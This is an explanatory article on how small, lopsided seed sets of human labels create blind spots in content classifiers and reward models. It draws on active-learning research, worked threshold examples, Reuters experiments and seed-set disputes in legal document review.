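# How the first human labels shape the oversight classifiers and reward models trained on them

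## What are the first labels, and what is built on them?

An oversight classifier sorts the inputs, outputs or actions of an AI system, or the content that users post on a website, into acceptable and unacceptable. A reward model scores the responses of another AI system, and training then pushes that system towards responses that score well. Both kinds of model learn from examples that people have labelled, rather than following hand-written rules. Developers gather a first batch of labelled examples, the *seed set*, and train a first model on it before using any model to help choose what people label.

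Seed sets are usually small and can be lopsided. If a seed set lacks some recognisable kind of bad comment, the model trained on it may repeatedly get that kind wrong, usually with high confidence. Such a gap is called a *blind spot*. More labels would normally close it, but in many systems the first model helps pick the examples that people label next, and it may pick more of what it already recognises. *Lock-in* occurs when a blind spot from the seed set survives later rounds of labelling and retraining. Researchers differ on how often this happens.

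### Finding the first examples

Suppose a forum wants a classifier for hateful comments and has millions of comments but no labels. The obvious first step is to pay people to label a random sample, but this finds few hateful comments if their *prevalence* is low. Prevalence is the share of all items that belong to the *target class*, here the hateful comments. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) points out that at a prevalence of 1%, 1,000 random labels yield about ten target cases.

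1% is a high estimate for hate speech. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets representative of a full day on Twitter, and estimated that 0.29% were hateful. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found a rate of 0.17% in random samples of the traffic to OpenAI's models, as reported in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. Some categories are far rarer. In *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, Attenberg and Provost (2009) worked on software that keeps advertisements off objectionable web pages, and put the rate for some kinds of page between one in ten thousand and one in ten million.

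Labels also cost money. For *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) spent about $5,000 to have three crowd workers judge each of 9,667 tweets, or roughly 50 cents a tweet. Hateful tweets are so rare on Twitter that finding fifty by random sampling would require labelling about 17,000 tweets, which would cost about $9,000 at that price.

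A smaller random sample is cheaper to label but may contain no hateful comments. A model trained on such a sample cannot help find hateful comments, and it cannot improve without them. Brangbour, Bruneau and colleagues call this a "chicken and egg problem" in *Cold Start Active Learning Strategies in the Context of Imbalanced Classification* (2022). The *cold start* is the stage when there are too few labels for the model to choose useful examples.

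So people search for target cases, and every search method favours some cases over others. The most common method is a list of keywords. A list of slurs finds many hateful comments but misses any that contain no listed slur. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a jibe at Republicans in which no single word is abusive. Many readers would not call it hateful at all, and that disagreement is a separate difficulty. Even carefully chosen keywords can produce a skewed sample. Silcock and Löwe note that "the pill" is too ambiguous to use in a search for news about contraception, and that articles containing the more precise-looking "birth control" lean heavily towards Catholic perspectives.

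The forum could instead reuse somebody else's labels. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data*, a 2020 survey of 63 datasets, judged nearly all of them radically unrepresentative. The survey also warns that researchers had collected more from far-right than from far-left communities, so classifiers pick up right-wing styles of speech along with hate. In one widely used dataset, two Twitter users wrote 65% of the hate speech.

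People can also invent examples. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI found few public examples of self-harm text, so they had the language model GPT-3 write some from templates with slots for the narrator, the kind of injury, the time and the type of text. This solves the shortage, but the variety of the results depends heavily on what the template writers thought to put in the slots.

Attenberg and Provost make the best case for deliberate search. They found that when the target class is very rare, searching for examples improves a classifier much faster than labelling whatever a model selects. However, they simulated the search by drawing at random from target cases that were already labelled. Real searchers do not draw at random, and Attenberg and Provost themselves warn that phrase filters bias the data towards particular kinds of objectionable page. Margatina and Aletras (2023) report in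 *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* that academic researchers also typically rely on existing labels, building the seed set by sampling evenly within each class, which practitioners cannot do when their comments are unlabelled.

### The first model and its errors

Say the forum chooses 50 hateful comments, found with a list of slurs, and 50 harmless ones drawn at random. Training adjusts the model until it gives the hateful examples scores near 1 and the harmless ones scores near 0. The model can then score any comment, and the forum flags those that score above a chosen *threshold*, perhaps 0.5, for removal or review.

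To see how well this works, the forum has people check 10,000 fresh comments. The counts here are invented, at a prevalence of 1%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Not hateful | 60 | 9,840 | 9,900 |
| Total | 120 | 9,880 | 10,000 |

*Recall* is the share of the target class that the classifier finds, here 60 of 100, or 60%. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that belong to the target class, here 60 of 120, or 50%. *F1* is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either one is low. Here it is about 0.55. Plain accuracy is a poor measure for a rare class, because a classifier that never flagged anything would sort 99% of these comments correctly, the same share as this one.

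A lower threshold catches more hateful comments but also flags more harmless ones, so recall rises while precision usually falls. On real tweets, Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold at which both were high, mainly because the classifiers mislabeled rude language as hate. The scores were much better for ranking tweets than for classifying them. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, which makes the ranking good enough for deciding which tweets human reviewers should check first.

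You can't tell from these numbers which hateful comments the classifier missed. Suppose 80 of the 100 contain a slur from the forum's list and 20 do not, and the classifier finds 58 of the 80 and 2 of the 20. Its *subgroup recall*, meaning recall measured separately on one kind of target case, is then 72.5% for comments with slurs and 10% for comments without. If it had found 48 and 12 instead, recall would be 60% for both kinds, but the table would be the same. To notice the difference, someone has to think of splitting the hateful comments this way and have enough labelled examples of each kind to measure recall separately.

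Test data can also make a model look better than it is. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian Twitter, compared a hate rate of 0.16% in real tweets with 31% in the usual English datasets, and found that tests on unrepresentative data greatly overstate how well classifiers work in use. If a forum tests its model on comments found with the same list of slurs, it will probably never see the 20 comments the model misses.

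### Choosing the next batch

The forum now has a first model and money for more labels. In *passive learning*, people label comments chosen without the model, such as another random draw. In *active learning*, the current model scores the unlabelled comments, and those scores help decide which ones people label. *Uncertainty sampling* picks comments with scores near 0.5, where the model's prediction is least certain. *Relevance feedback* picks the comments with the highest scores. People label the batch, the forum adds it to the labelled set and retrains the model, and the cycle repeats until the results are good enough or the money runs out. Legal document review uses the same loop to find the documents that a party must hand over in a lawsuit.

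In each round of their experiments, Silcock and Löwe train a new classifier on the whole labelled set, starting from the same pretrained language model. The previous classifier affects the new one only by influencing which documents people labelled, so if a blind spot lasts through ten rounds in a setup like this, it does so through the labelled data.

Developers accept the risk because active learning finds rare cases much faster. OpenAI's system mixes three streams: random samples, samples that score above a threshold, and samples for which the model's prediction is uncertain. Markov and colleagues tested this mixture against purely random selection. They started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds. In each round, the model scored 500,000 pieces of real traffic and people labelled about 2,000 of them. Hateful content made up 3.09% of the mixed selection and 0.17% of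 the random one, an eighteenfold gain, and classifiers trained on the mixed selection improved more in every category. Those figures don't show how varied the extra hateful texts were. The random stream at least gives every kind of text some chance of reaching a labeller, whatever score the model assigns it.

### Reward models learn from comparisons

For a reward model, people usually do not mark responses as good or bad. They see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, which is often easier to do reliably than giving each a mark out of ten. The reward model has to turn many such choices into a score for each response. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common kind does so with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of responses a and b, then

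P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

If a scores 2 and the alternative scores 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose a in about 73% of comparisons. Equal scores give 0.5. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73 because only the difference counts, so a reward of 12 has no meaning on its own. In practice, developers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and train both together until they assign high probability to the choices people made.

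The seed set of a reward model is its first collection of comparisons between answers. If no pair contrasts an answer that invents a source with one that doesn't, the set contains no direct evidence about invented sources, and how the model scores them depends on what it infers from other differences. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that choices about preference data determine which distinctions a reward model can learn.

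Reward model training also forms a loop, though a less direct one. In the original procedure, which *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) summarises, developers collect comparisons of the trained model's recent behaviour, fit the reward model to them, train the model on the resulting scores, and repeat. The reward model affects later labels even if it doesn't pick the pairs to be labelled, because it changes what the trained model produces, and people's next comparisons are of that output.

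### Three routes from the first labels to later models

The first labels can affect a later model through the examples it was trained on, the examples it selects for labeling next, and how people come to define the category.

The training data affects how a model performs even if nobody runs a second round. OpenAI's classifier gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" sign, which Markov and colleagues tentatively traced to early training data full of hateful tweets. *HateDay* (2024), which tested hate speech detectors on a representative day of tweets, found better detection where the groups covered by academic datasets matched the groups that people actually attack. It found no such relation with the amount of detection resources. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the idea that a model does best on the kinds of cases in its training data.

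When the model is used to choose which examples are labelled next, a gap in the data can cause further gaps. A first classifier may give low scores to the kinds of target case that its seed set lacked, and a method that selects by score may then never send them to a labeller. In the extreme case, a whole group of similar target cases goes unlabelled because the model classifies them as harmless with high confidence. Such a group is called a *missed cluster*. Passive learning, which picks examples at random, avoids this problem, but its batches may still contain very few target cases.

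In the third route, people revise the labelling guidelines after seeing early examples. Rahman and colleagues labelled 4,668 tweets as a pilot, found that workers were marking many pornographic tweets as hateful, and rewrote the guidelines before labelling their main set. OpenAI's team likewise held regular sessions on borderline examples and revised its instructions afterwards. This is good practice, but the written policy then tends to cover the cases that have come up, and may have no rule for a kind of comment that never did. The evidence for this route is thinner than for the others. Both teams show that early examples changed the instructions, but neither tested whether a different early batch would have led to a different definition.

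### A slow start or lock-in

Most first models are poor because they have few labels, so a poor first model is not in itself a sign of lock-in. OpenAI's self-harm classifier, trained on public data alone, scored 0.063 on a measure that summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Adding invented examples, which were meant to improve the training data more broadly, raised the score to 0.086. With 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic, it reached 0.621. More labels largely fixed the problem, although the classifier may still have missed some kind of self-harm text that a single overall score would not reveal.

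In the forum's case, one hateful comment in five contains no listed slur. A random batch of 1,000 comments will include about two of these, and ten batches about twenty. Random sampling is a slow and expensive way to find them, but it does find them. Suppose instead that the model chooses the batches and scores these comments around 0.02. Relevance feedback will skip them because it selects comments with high scores, and uncertainty sampling will skip them because it selects comments with scores near 0.5. The tenth batch may contain no more of them than the first. Meanwhile, overall recall can climb from 60% towards 80% as the model improves on comments with slurs, so the learning curve will look healthy to the forum.

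Tracking recall on hateful comments without slurs from round to round would distinguish a slow start from lock-in. In a slow start, this recall rises as labels accumulate, whereas under lock-in it stays low while recall on everything else improves. Lock-in is not inevitable, because hateful comments with and without slurs have much in common, and training on one kind may raise the scores of the other enough for some to reach a labeller. Margatina and Aletras cite a 2019 study by Prabhu and colleagues in which the choice of seed set made no difference for any of the methods considered.

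## How can a model fail to notice what its first examples left out?

A classifier gives every comment a score, including comments unlike anything in its training data. Suppose that the forum's first model uses a single feature, whether a comment contains a listed slur. All 50 hateful comments in the seed set contain one and the harmless comments do not, so training might settle on the rule

score = 1/(1 + exp(4 − 8s)),

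where s is 1 if the comment contains a slur and 0 if it doesn't. A comment with a slur scores 0.98 and a comment without one scores 0.02. A hateful comment without a slur also scores 0.02, because the rule has no other information to use. That low score looks the same as the score of a comment that closely resembles dozens of harmless examples.

Real classifiers use many more features, but a similar problem arises whenever a model is more confident about items farther from its decision boundary, the line between the items it accepts and those it rejects. *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning* (Tomanek, Laws and colleagues, 2009) points out that a cluster of items missing from the seed set can lie far from that boundary on the wrong side, which makes the model confident but wrong about the whole cluster.

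Uncertainty sampling draws each batch from near the model's decision boundary, which retraining moves only a little at a time. Every label can therefore be correct while none covers the kind of example the first set left out. Lesci and Vlachos (2024), in *AnchorAL*, call this *path dependence*. When the target class is rare, they argue, a first model tends to predict the common class almost everywhere and is uncertain only around the few target cases it has already seen. If those cases all come from one cluster, the labelling budget can run out before sampling reaches another.

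### An example on a line

Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, gave an example small enough to work through exactly, and Dasgupta's survey *Two faces of active learning* uses it again. Each item is a point on a line, and its true label is positive or negative. The only classifiers allowed are thresholds, which call everything to their right positive and everything to their left negative. The points fall into four groups, here lettered from left to right:

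| Group | Share of the data | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | All negative |
| B | 5% | All positive |
| C | 5% | Left half negative, right half positive |
| D | 45% | All positive |

No threshold gets everything right, because the positive points in B lie to the left of the negative points in C. The error of a threshold is the share of positives to its left plus the share of negatives to its right:

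| Position of the threshold | Positives to its left | Negatives to its right | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between A and B | None | Half of C (2.5%) | 2.5% |
| Between B and C | B (5%) | Half of C (2.5%) | 7.5% |
| Middle of C | B (5%) | None | 5% |
| Between C and D | B and half of C (7.5%) | None | 7.5% |

The best threshold therefore lies between A and B, with an error of 2.5%.

If uncertainty sampling starts from a few random seed labels, they often all come from A and D, which hold 90% of the data. With ten labels, this happens about 35% of the time. The first threshold then falls between the negative seeds on the left and the positive seeds on the right. In the example, it lands in C, at the centre of the line.

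The nearest unlabelled point is also in C. The threshold moves left if that point's label is positive and right if it is negative. Each new label narrows the range, and the threshold settles in the middle of C. It classifies A, C and D perfectly but gets all of B wrong, for an error of 5%.

More labels do not help, because they all come from C. The points in B lie well to the left of the threshold, so the classifier treats them as clear negatives, and there is always an unlabelled point closer to the threshold for uncertainty sampling to select. Dasgupta's argument assumes an unlimited supply of points. A real pool is finite, but in a pool of a million items C would contain 50,000, and uncertainty sampling would select those before any from B.

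A learning method is *consistent* if its error approaches the lowest error available to it as labels accumulate. Uncertainty sampling is inconsistent in this example because its error stays at 5% however many labels people supply. Beygelzimer and Dasgupta (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, note that many earlier active learning algorithms can also be inconsistent when no allowed classifier fits the data perfectly, and propose reweighting the labels to correct the bias. *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) describes the general danger as stopping too early in a region that still contains undetected detail.

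In this example, the timing of a label matters a great deal. If the seed set had contained one point from B and none from C, the first threshold would have fallen between the negative seeds in A and the positive seed in B. Uncertainty sampling would then have converged on the gap between those groups, where the error is 2.5%. If someone instead supplies the same label after the learner has collected 100 negative labels from the left half of C, those labels make the blind spot harder to correct. A learner that minimises mistakes on its labelled points will leave the threshold in C, because moving it would fix one mistake and create 100.

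Labelling randomly chosen points avoids this error. Of 1,000 such points, about 50 come from B and 25 from the left half of C. The learner therefore chooses a threshold between A and B, which misclassifies only the 25 points from C, over one in the middle of C, which misclassifies the 50 from B.

Without the trap, though, random labelling needs far more labels. If a single threshold separated positives from negatives perfectly, repeatedly selecting the middle point would be a binary search. Dasgupta calculates that about 20 labels could then be as useful as a million random ones. The gain comes from ignoring regions where the answer seems settled, which is also how the learner overlooks B. Dasgupta expects the problem to be worse with many features, because there are more places where a group like B could be missed.

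### Missed clusters in news stories

A text classifier has many more options than a threshold on a line, so the example shows only that this failure can happen. The best-known early evidence from text is in *Performance thresholding in practical text classification* (Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen, 2006), which later researchers cite for the *missed cluster effect*. Their 2007 follow-up, *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints*, reports that after 100 rounds of active learning, about a third of the relevant documents in a collection of Reuters news stories were in missed clusters.

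The follow-up used 400,001 stories, split at random into a training pool and a test set, and 43 chosen categories. The rarest category covered 0.004% of stories and the most common 47%. Each category started with a seed set of five relevant and five irrelevant stories drawn at random, followed by 200 rounds of uncertainty sampling. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which draws a straight boundary through a space of word frequencies.

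GVIO, Reuters' code for stories about war and civil war, shows how much this process could miss. After 200 rounds, the classifier's recall was 54%, while a classifier trained on every label in the pool reached 77%. The first classifier had seen only 66 relevant stories, so a shortage of labels may explain some of the difference. Velipasaoglu and colleagues treat the gap as a sign of possible missed clusters, not as proof.

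After 50 rounds, they also looked for missing stories by searching the unlabelled pool for words characteristic of the stories labelled so far. Relevant stories were about 15 times as common in the search results as in the whole pool, and the classifier was wrongly rejecting most of the relevant stories the search found.

The other categories varied widely. In 12 of the 43, the final classifier had precision above 80% but recall below 30%, so someone who checked only the stories it flagged would have thought it was working well. These classifiers were trained on between 12 and 67 relevant stories each. A lack of examples again explains part of the shortfall, but the number of examples clearly wasn't the only factor. The Nepal category reached 90% recall with 30 relevant examples, while the category coded E51 reached only 23% with 67. Stories about Nepal presumably share a few distinctive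 words, such as the country's name, so examples of some help the classifier find the rest.

Schütze and colleagues also argued in the original 2006 paper that active learning makes it hard to tell whether the classifier has learned a category at all, because the training set is unrepresentative. They found evidence that no general and efficient method removes this bias, although they identified situations in which active learning succeeds anyway. The classifiers in all of these experiments learned about words only from the labelled stories, whereas pretrained language models already have a great deal of information about language before any labelling begins.

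### What has to go wrong

This kind of lock-in occurs only when a cluster is separate from the labelled examples, the model makes a confident wrong prediction about it, and the rule for choosing what to label next relies on that prediction. These conditions affect uncertainty sampling, relevance feedback and random sampling to different degrees.

A cluster is separate in this sense if labels for other cases barely change its scores. On the forum, hateful comments without slurs are more separate if they use coded phrases that appear nowhere else than if they attack the same groups as the comments with slurs.

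Tomanek and colleagues tested the effect of separating classes in named entity recognition, the task of marking the names of people, diseases and other things in text. They combined news and medical sentences so that names of people, the rarer class, never appeared in the same sentence as names of cancers. They then started uncertainty sampling from 20 sentences that contained neither. The learner ignored names of people for more than 4,000 words when it selected individual words, and for almost 30,000 when it selected whole sentences. During that time, its confidence was high on the names it mislabeled.

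The model eventually recovered because it occasionally mistook a person's name for an uncertain example of a cancer name and selected it for labelling. The correct label lowered the model's confidence about other people's names, so it selected more of them, and performance rose steeply. If the labellers had stopped before this point, the model would have performed reasonably well on cancers while barely recognising people. On a real biomedical collection, where 26% of the sentences containing the common class also contained the rare one, selecting whole sentences largely avoided the problem, because people given a sentence selected for one name also labelled the other.

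Relevance feedback depends on separation differently, because it selects the highest-scoring items first and moves down the ranking as people label them. If comments with coded phrases score 0.1 and ordinary harmless comments score 0.02, relevance feedback will reach the coded phrases after it runs out of obvious cases. This could take a long time. On Dasgupta's line, where scores rise to the right, it would go through all of D and C, half of the data, before reaching B. But when the target class is rare, there are far fewer obvious cases, and a review that gets through all of them has a better chance of finding the rest. Random sampling ignores the model's scores, so its chance of selecting a cluster depends only on how common the cluster is.

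Which mistakes go unnoticed also depends on the selection method. Uncertainty sampling selects a hateful comment if it scores 0.5 but skips it at 0.02. Relevance feedback may skip it at both scores if plenty of comments score 0.9, but it is good at exposing confident false alarms. For example, a news report that quotes a slur might score 0.98. Relevance feedback would select it at once and people would correct the mistake, while uncertainty sampling would skip it.

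When the current model guides which documents are labeled next, its mistakes leave gaps in the next model's training data. Silcock and Löwe argue that to overcome a biased seed set, a method has to select some documents that the current classifier doesn't rate as likely members of the target class. Developers can't direct the method to the missing parts of the class because they don't know what those parts are. The problem gets worse when the target class is rare. In experiments on text classification, including web pages with adult content or weapons, Attenberg and Provost found that relying on a poor early model led active learning to repeat the same mistakes. It often selected mostly harmless pages, while important parts of the target class remained absent from the training data.

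A preference for uncertain items need not exclude everything else. Raj and Bach (2021), in *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, studied a rule that labels each item with probability

1/(1 + μ|f|),

where f is the classifier's raw score, equal to zero at the boundary, and μ controls how strongly the rule favours uncertain items. If μ is 1, an item on the boundary always gets a label, and an item with a raw score of 9 or −9 has a one in ten chance. The probability shrinks with distance but never reaches zero. For data that a linear classifier can separate with some room to spare, Raj and Bach proved that the expected error falls towards zero, at a rate of at least 1/n after n items have passed through the system. With noisy data, their guarantee includes an extra term that grows with the noise. Dasgupta's example breaks both assumptions, since no threshold separates its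 classes and its learner only ever selects the closest point.

### When the bias lowers error

Training on an unrepresentative set of selected examples can also improve a classifier. David Lewis and William Gale, who introduced uncertainty sampling in 1994, trained text classifiers for ten categories. For six of them, a classifier trained on 999 selected examples had a better average F-score than one trained on all 319,463. Mussmann and Liang explain how selection can both improve a classifier and miss clusters in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss* (2018).

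Developers usually care about the *zero-one loss*, the share of items that a classifier gets wrong. This is hard to minimise directly, so training minimises a smoother substitute, such as the logistic loss, which penalises a mistake more heavily the further the item lies on the wrong side of the boundary. Training on a random sample can therefore minimise the logistic loss without minimising the error, because a few distant items can pull the boundary to where it misclassifies a larger number of ordinary ones.

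Uncertainty sampling concentrates on items near the boundary. These are the items whose classification would change if the boundary moved slightly, so their labels show which direction would reduce the error. Mussmann and Liang express this as

E[∇ℓ(z, θ)] = η∇Z(θ).

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, ℓ(z, θ) is the training loss on a newly selected item z, Z is a slightly smoothed version of the error rate over all items, η is a positive number, and ∇ denotes the gradient, the direction of steepest increase. Training moves against the gradient, so on average a new label pushes the classifier towards a lower error rate, even though training minimises a different loss. With random sampling, a new label on average pushes the classifier towards a lower logistic loss instead.

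This process only moves toward lower error from wherever the seed set places it. On Dasgupta's line, the error is 5% in the middle of C and 2.5% between A and B, but it rises to 7.5% between those two points. A threshold that starts in C moves to the 5% point, a *local minimum*, and stays there because it would have to pass through higher error to reach the 2.5% point. Mussmann and Liang interpret Dasgupta and Hsu's example this way, and they report seeing the missed cluster effect in their own experiment.

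That experiment used points in four clusters, two for each class, and began with two labelled points, one from each class. Depending on those two points, uncertainty sampling settled at an error of about 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. The classifier with the lowest logistic loss, which ordinary training aims to find, had an error of about 20%, so uncertainty sampling could halve that error or double it.

On real data, the bias usually increased error. Mussmann and Liang ran 2,860 trials on 22 datasets, with random seed sets of 2 to 7,000 items. Some runs ended with a lower error than training on all the data, but on most datasets, uncertainty sampling had a higher average error than random sampling for most seed sizes. Larger seed sets reduced both the average error and the variation between runs. The trials measured each classifier's final error but not how quickly it got there, and speed is the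 main reason people use active learning.

In the four-cluster experiment, each of the four final classifiers got one whole cluster wrong, even in the successful runs. The one with a 10% error was best because the cluster it got wrong was the smallest. A developer who cared only about overall error would rightly prefer it to a classifier with a 20% error, but it might be unacceptable if the misclassified 10% consisted of all the threats written in one dialect.

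*Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification* (2019) found no evidence that uncertainty sampling left the final labelled set with a lopsided mix of classes, even when each batch was large. This is good evidence against a common worry about active learning, but a labelled set with a balanced mix of classes can still leave out some kinds of examples within a class. For instance, it could contain plenty of hateful comments, all of which include a slur.

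## Did the choice of first documents matter in legal document review?

Parties to American lawsuits must search their own documents and hand over the relevant ones when the other side asks for them. Reading a million emails costs too much, so lawyers often use *technology-assisted review* (TAR). They label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, train software on the labels, and use its scores to decide what else to read or hand over. If the first labeled documents, called the seed set, don't include some kind of damaging email, the software may never flag emails of that kind. Lawyers have argued about this risk since 2012, and researchers have tested it more directly in document review than in most other fields.

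How much the seed set could matter depends on which generation of software a party uses. As Grossman and Cormack (2018) explain in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, TAR 1.0 has a finite training phase. Lawyers label documents until the software seems accurate enough, apply it once to the whole collection, and then usually read only what it marks as relevant. The training documents can come from passive learning or uncertainty sampling. TAR 2.0 uses *continuous active learning*, in which relevance feedback continues until reviewers find hardly any more relevant documents. Grossman and Cormack developed this method, use it and recommend it, and they produced much of the evidence in its favour.

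### Demands to see the seed set

In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Judge Andrew Peck of the federal court in New York gave what appears to be the first judicial approval of technology-assisted review (TAR). The defendant MSL had offered to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document it reviewed for the seed set, whether relevant or not. Peck recommended that lawyers in future cases at least discuss doing the same.

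An opponent has good reason to want the documents labelled irrelevant too, because a damaging email mislabelled as irrelevant trains the software to reject similar ones. In January 2015, the parties in a dispute between Bridgestone and IBM told the judge that some seed documents listed as irrelevant were actually relevant. In the litigation over the drug Actos, experts from both sides labelled the seed set together.

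Three years after *Da Silva Moore*, Peck (2015) reviewed these cases in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A.* and found judges split on whether to force disclosure. One had ordered a party to show the other side its whole seed set. Another, in litigation over Biomet's hip implants, found no authority for such an order but suggested that the company rethink its refusal. Facciola and Favro (2015), in *Safeguarding the Seed Set*, argued against forced disclosure because the law may protect a seed set as lawyers' work product. Weiner and Backhouse (2019) quote the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, describing the disclosure of training documents as "one of the most contentious issues" in TAR.

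Disputes continued after courts accepted the technology. *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) describes a housing discrimination suit against New York City in which the plaintiffs said the city had trained its software badly. In 2017 the court disagreed, but it examined the process privately and ordered the city to give more details of the training. In a 2020 case over the drug valsartan, the court let the requesting party inspect 5,000 documents that the other side considered irrelevant.

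These demands rested on a statistical argument that Schieneman and Gricks set out in 2013. *Evaluation of Seed Set Selection Approaches and Active Learning Strategies* (Mahoney, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) summarizes their view that a seed set should represent the collection and should therefore come from random sampling, because lawyers' own choices could bias the results. American lawyers must also certify that they have made a reasonable search, and a lawyer who picked only the most obvious examples might struggle to defend the search as reasonable.

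Grossman and Cormack replied in *Comments on "The Implications of Rule 26(g)"* (2014) that seeing the seed set gives the other side "false comfort". Peck quoted this in *Rio Tinto* and added that under continuous active learning the contents of the seed set are "much less significant". He suggested that an opponent could instead look for gaps in the documents it received, ask for an estimate of recall, or have people check a sample of those rejected.

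Lawyers and scholars have often cited Peck's remark, but it was not a ruling. The parties had already agreed on what to disclose, so he had nothing to decide. Rio Tinto's plan was closer to TAR 1.0, with training rounds until the measurements were satisfactory and a final check on rejected documents. Peck cited two works for the remark, both by Grossman and Cormack, so it rests on their evidence, which comes mainly from one experiment.

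### Eight simulated reviews

In *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2014), Cormack and Grossman simulated reviews of eight document collections that people had already labelled. Four came from a 2009 research competition and four from actual legal matters. Each collection held between about 290,000 and 1.1 million documents, of which 0.25% to 3.92% were relevant. One request was for anything about fantasy football and gambling on football, and another was for anything about whether a company would meet its financial forecasts.

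Whenever the software asked for a label, the simulation supplied the one that a human reviewer had given earlier, mistakes included. Cormack and Grossman measured the results against a separate, more authoritative set of labels. By those labels, the simulated reviewer recognised between 84% and 100% of the relevant documents, depending on the matter. It sometimes marked far too many documents as relevant. In Matter A, only 31% of the documents it marked as relevant were correctly marked. It also gave a document the same label every time, whereas a real reviewer's idea of relevance can shift during the work.

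The study compared three protocols, each of which began with 1,000 documents and added 1,000 at a time. Continuous active learning started from a random selection of documents that matched a keyword search. Uncertainty sampling started from the same documents, while passive learning trained on random documents. In both of these protocols, people read down the final ranking once training stopped. The study measured how many documents people had to read, including those used for training, to find 75% of the relevant ones.

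Cormack and Grossman also repeated the two active methods with random seeds. The figures below are in thousands of documents:

| Matter | Prevalence | Continuous active learning, keyword seeds | Continuous active learning, random seeds | Uncertainty sampling, keyword seeds | Uncertainty sampling, random seeds | Passive learning, all random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 0.34% | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 56 |
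| 202 | 1.31% | 11 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 26 |
| 203 | 0.25% | 6 | 637 | 6 | 614 | 99 |
| 207 | 1.22% | 11 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 35 |
| A | 0.36% | 11 | 15 | 12 | 15 | 85 |
| B | 1.52% | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 0.48% | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| D | 3.92% | 18 | 19 | 18 | 19 | 37 |

With keyword seeds, lawyers had to read less under continuous active learning than under passive learning in all eight matters, and only about a sixteenth as much in Matter 203. The figures for uncertainty sampling are almost as good, but they assume that the lawyers stopped training at the best possible moment, which they could know only in hindsight. In Matter A, stopping after 2,000 training documents would have raised the total they had to read with uncertainty sampling from 12,000 documents to 210,000.

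Apart from Matter 203, switching from keyword to random seeds never changed the total effort for continuous active learning by more than 4,000 documents. Total effort measures lock-in only indirectly. A more direct measure is the share of relevant documents that each keyword search matched, which Cormack and Grossman recorded. In Matter C, the search matched only 26%. To reach 75% recall, the review had to find at least another 49% that the search had missed, so nearly two-thirds of the relevant documents it found could not have been in the keyword seed set. In Matter 201, where the search was for "pre-pay" or "swap", the same calculation gives at least 42%.

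That is strong evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that a review starting from a list of search terms will find only documents containing those terms. The relevant emails in a lawsuit presumably share names, projects and phrasing even when they don't share the search terms, and the software can use those similarities to get from one document to the next.

The choice of training documents mattered much more when the software had no part in it. Cormack and Grossman also ran passive learning with every training document drawn from the keyword search. This cut the number of documents to be read from 99,000 to 16,000 in Matter 203, but nearly doubled it in Matter B, from 20,000 to 39,000. An opponent in a lawsuit therefore had good reason to care where the training documents came from when passive learning was used.

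### Matter 203

In Matter 203, the random seed set contained two relevant documents out of 1,000. Continuous active learning then needed 637,000 of the collection's 723,537 documents to reach 75% recall. This was worse than reviewing the documents in random order, which would be expected to take about 543,000.

At a prevalence of 0.25%, a random sample of 1,000 documents contains two or fewer relevant ones about 54% of the time, so this sample was not unusually unlucky. About 3.4% of the documents that matched the keyword search were relevant, so 1,000 of them would include roughly 34. Content classifiers ordinarily face prevalence as low as Matter 203's, which is close to the 0.29% that Tonneau and colleagues estimated for hateful tweets.

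Passive learning also began with 1,000 random documents, yet it needed only 99,000. It kept adding random documents, a few of which were relevant, while both active methods relied on a model that had learned from two relevant examples. Cormack and Grossman later suggested that with so few examples, the learning algorithm may have fitted the examples' quirks instead of anything general about relevance.

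The software could not find the target class at all, so this was a failed cold start rather than a blind spot, and lawyers would notice it. Under one stopping rule that Grossman and Cormack recommend, a review ends once irrelevant documents outnumber relevant ones by more than 1,000. The first batch had 998 irrelevant documents and two relevant ones, so five more irrelevant documents in a row would end the review. Lawyers who expected hundreds of relevant emails would not accept a total of two. If the software had instead found most of the relevant documents but none from one department, the totals would not have looked odd.

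### Starting from a single document

The obvious remedy is to include at least one relevant document in the seed set. In *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, Cormack and Grossman (2015) started with only one.

A classifier also needs irrelevant examples, so the software picks 100 random documents, treats them as irrelevant for one round of training, and then returns them to the pool. A person reads the single highest-scoring document and labels it. The software then retrains with a new random 100, and the batches that people read grow by about 10% each round.

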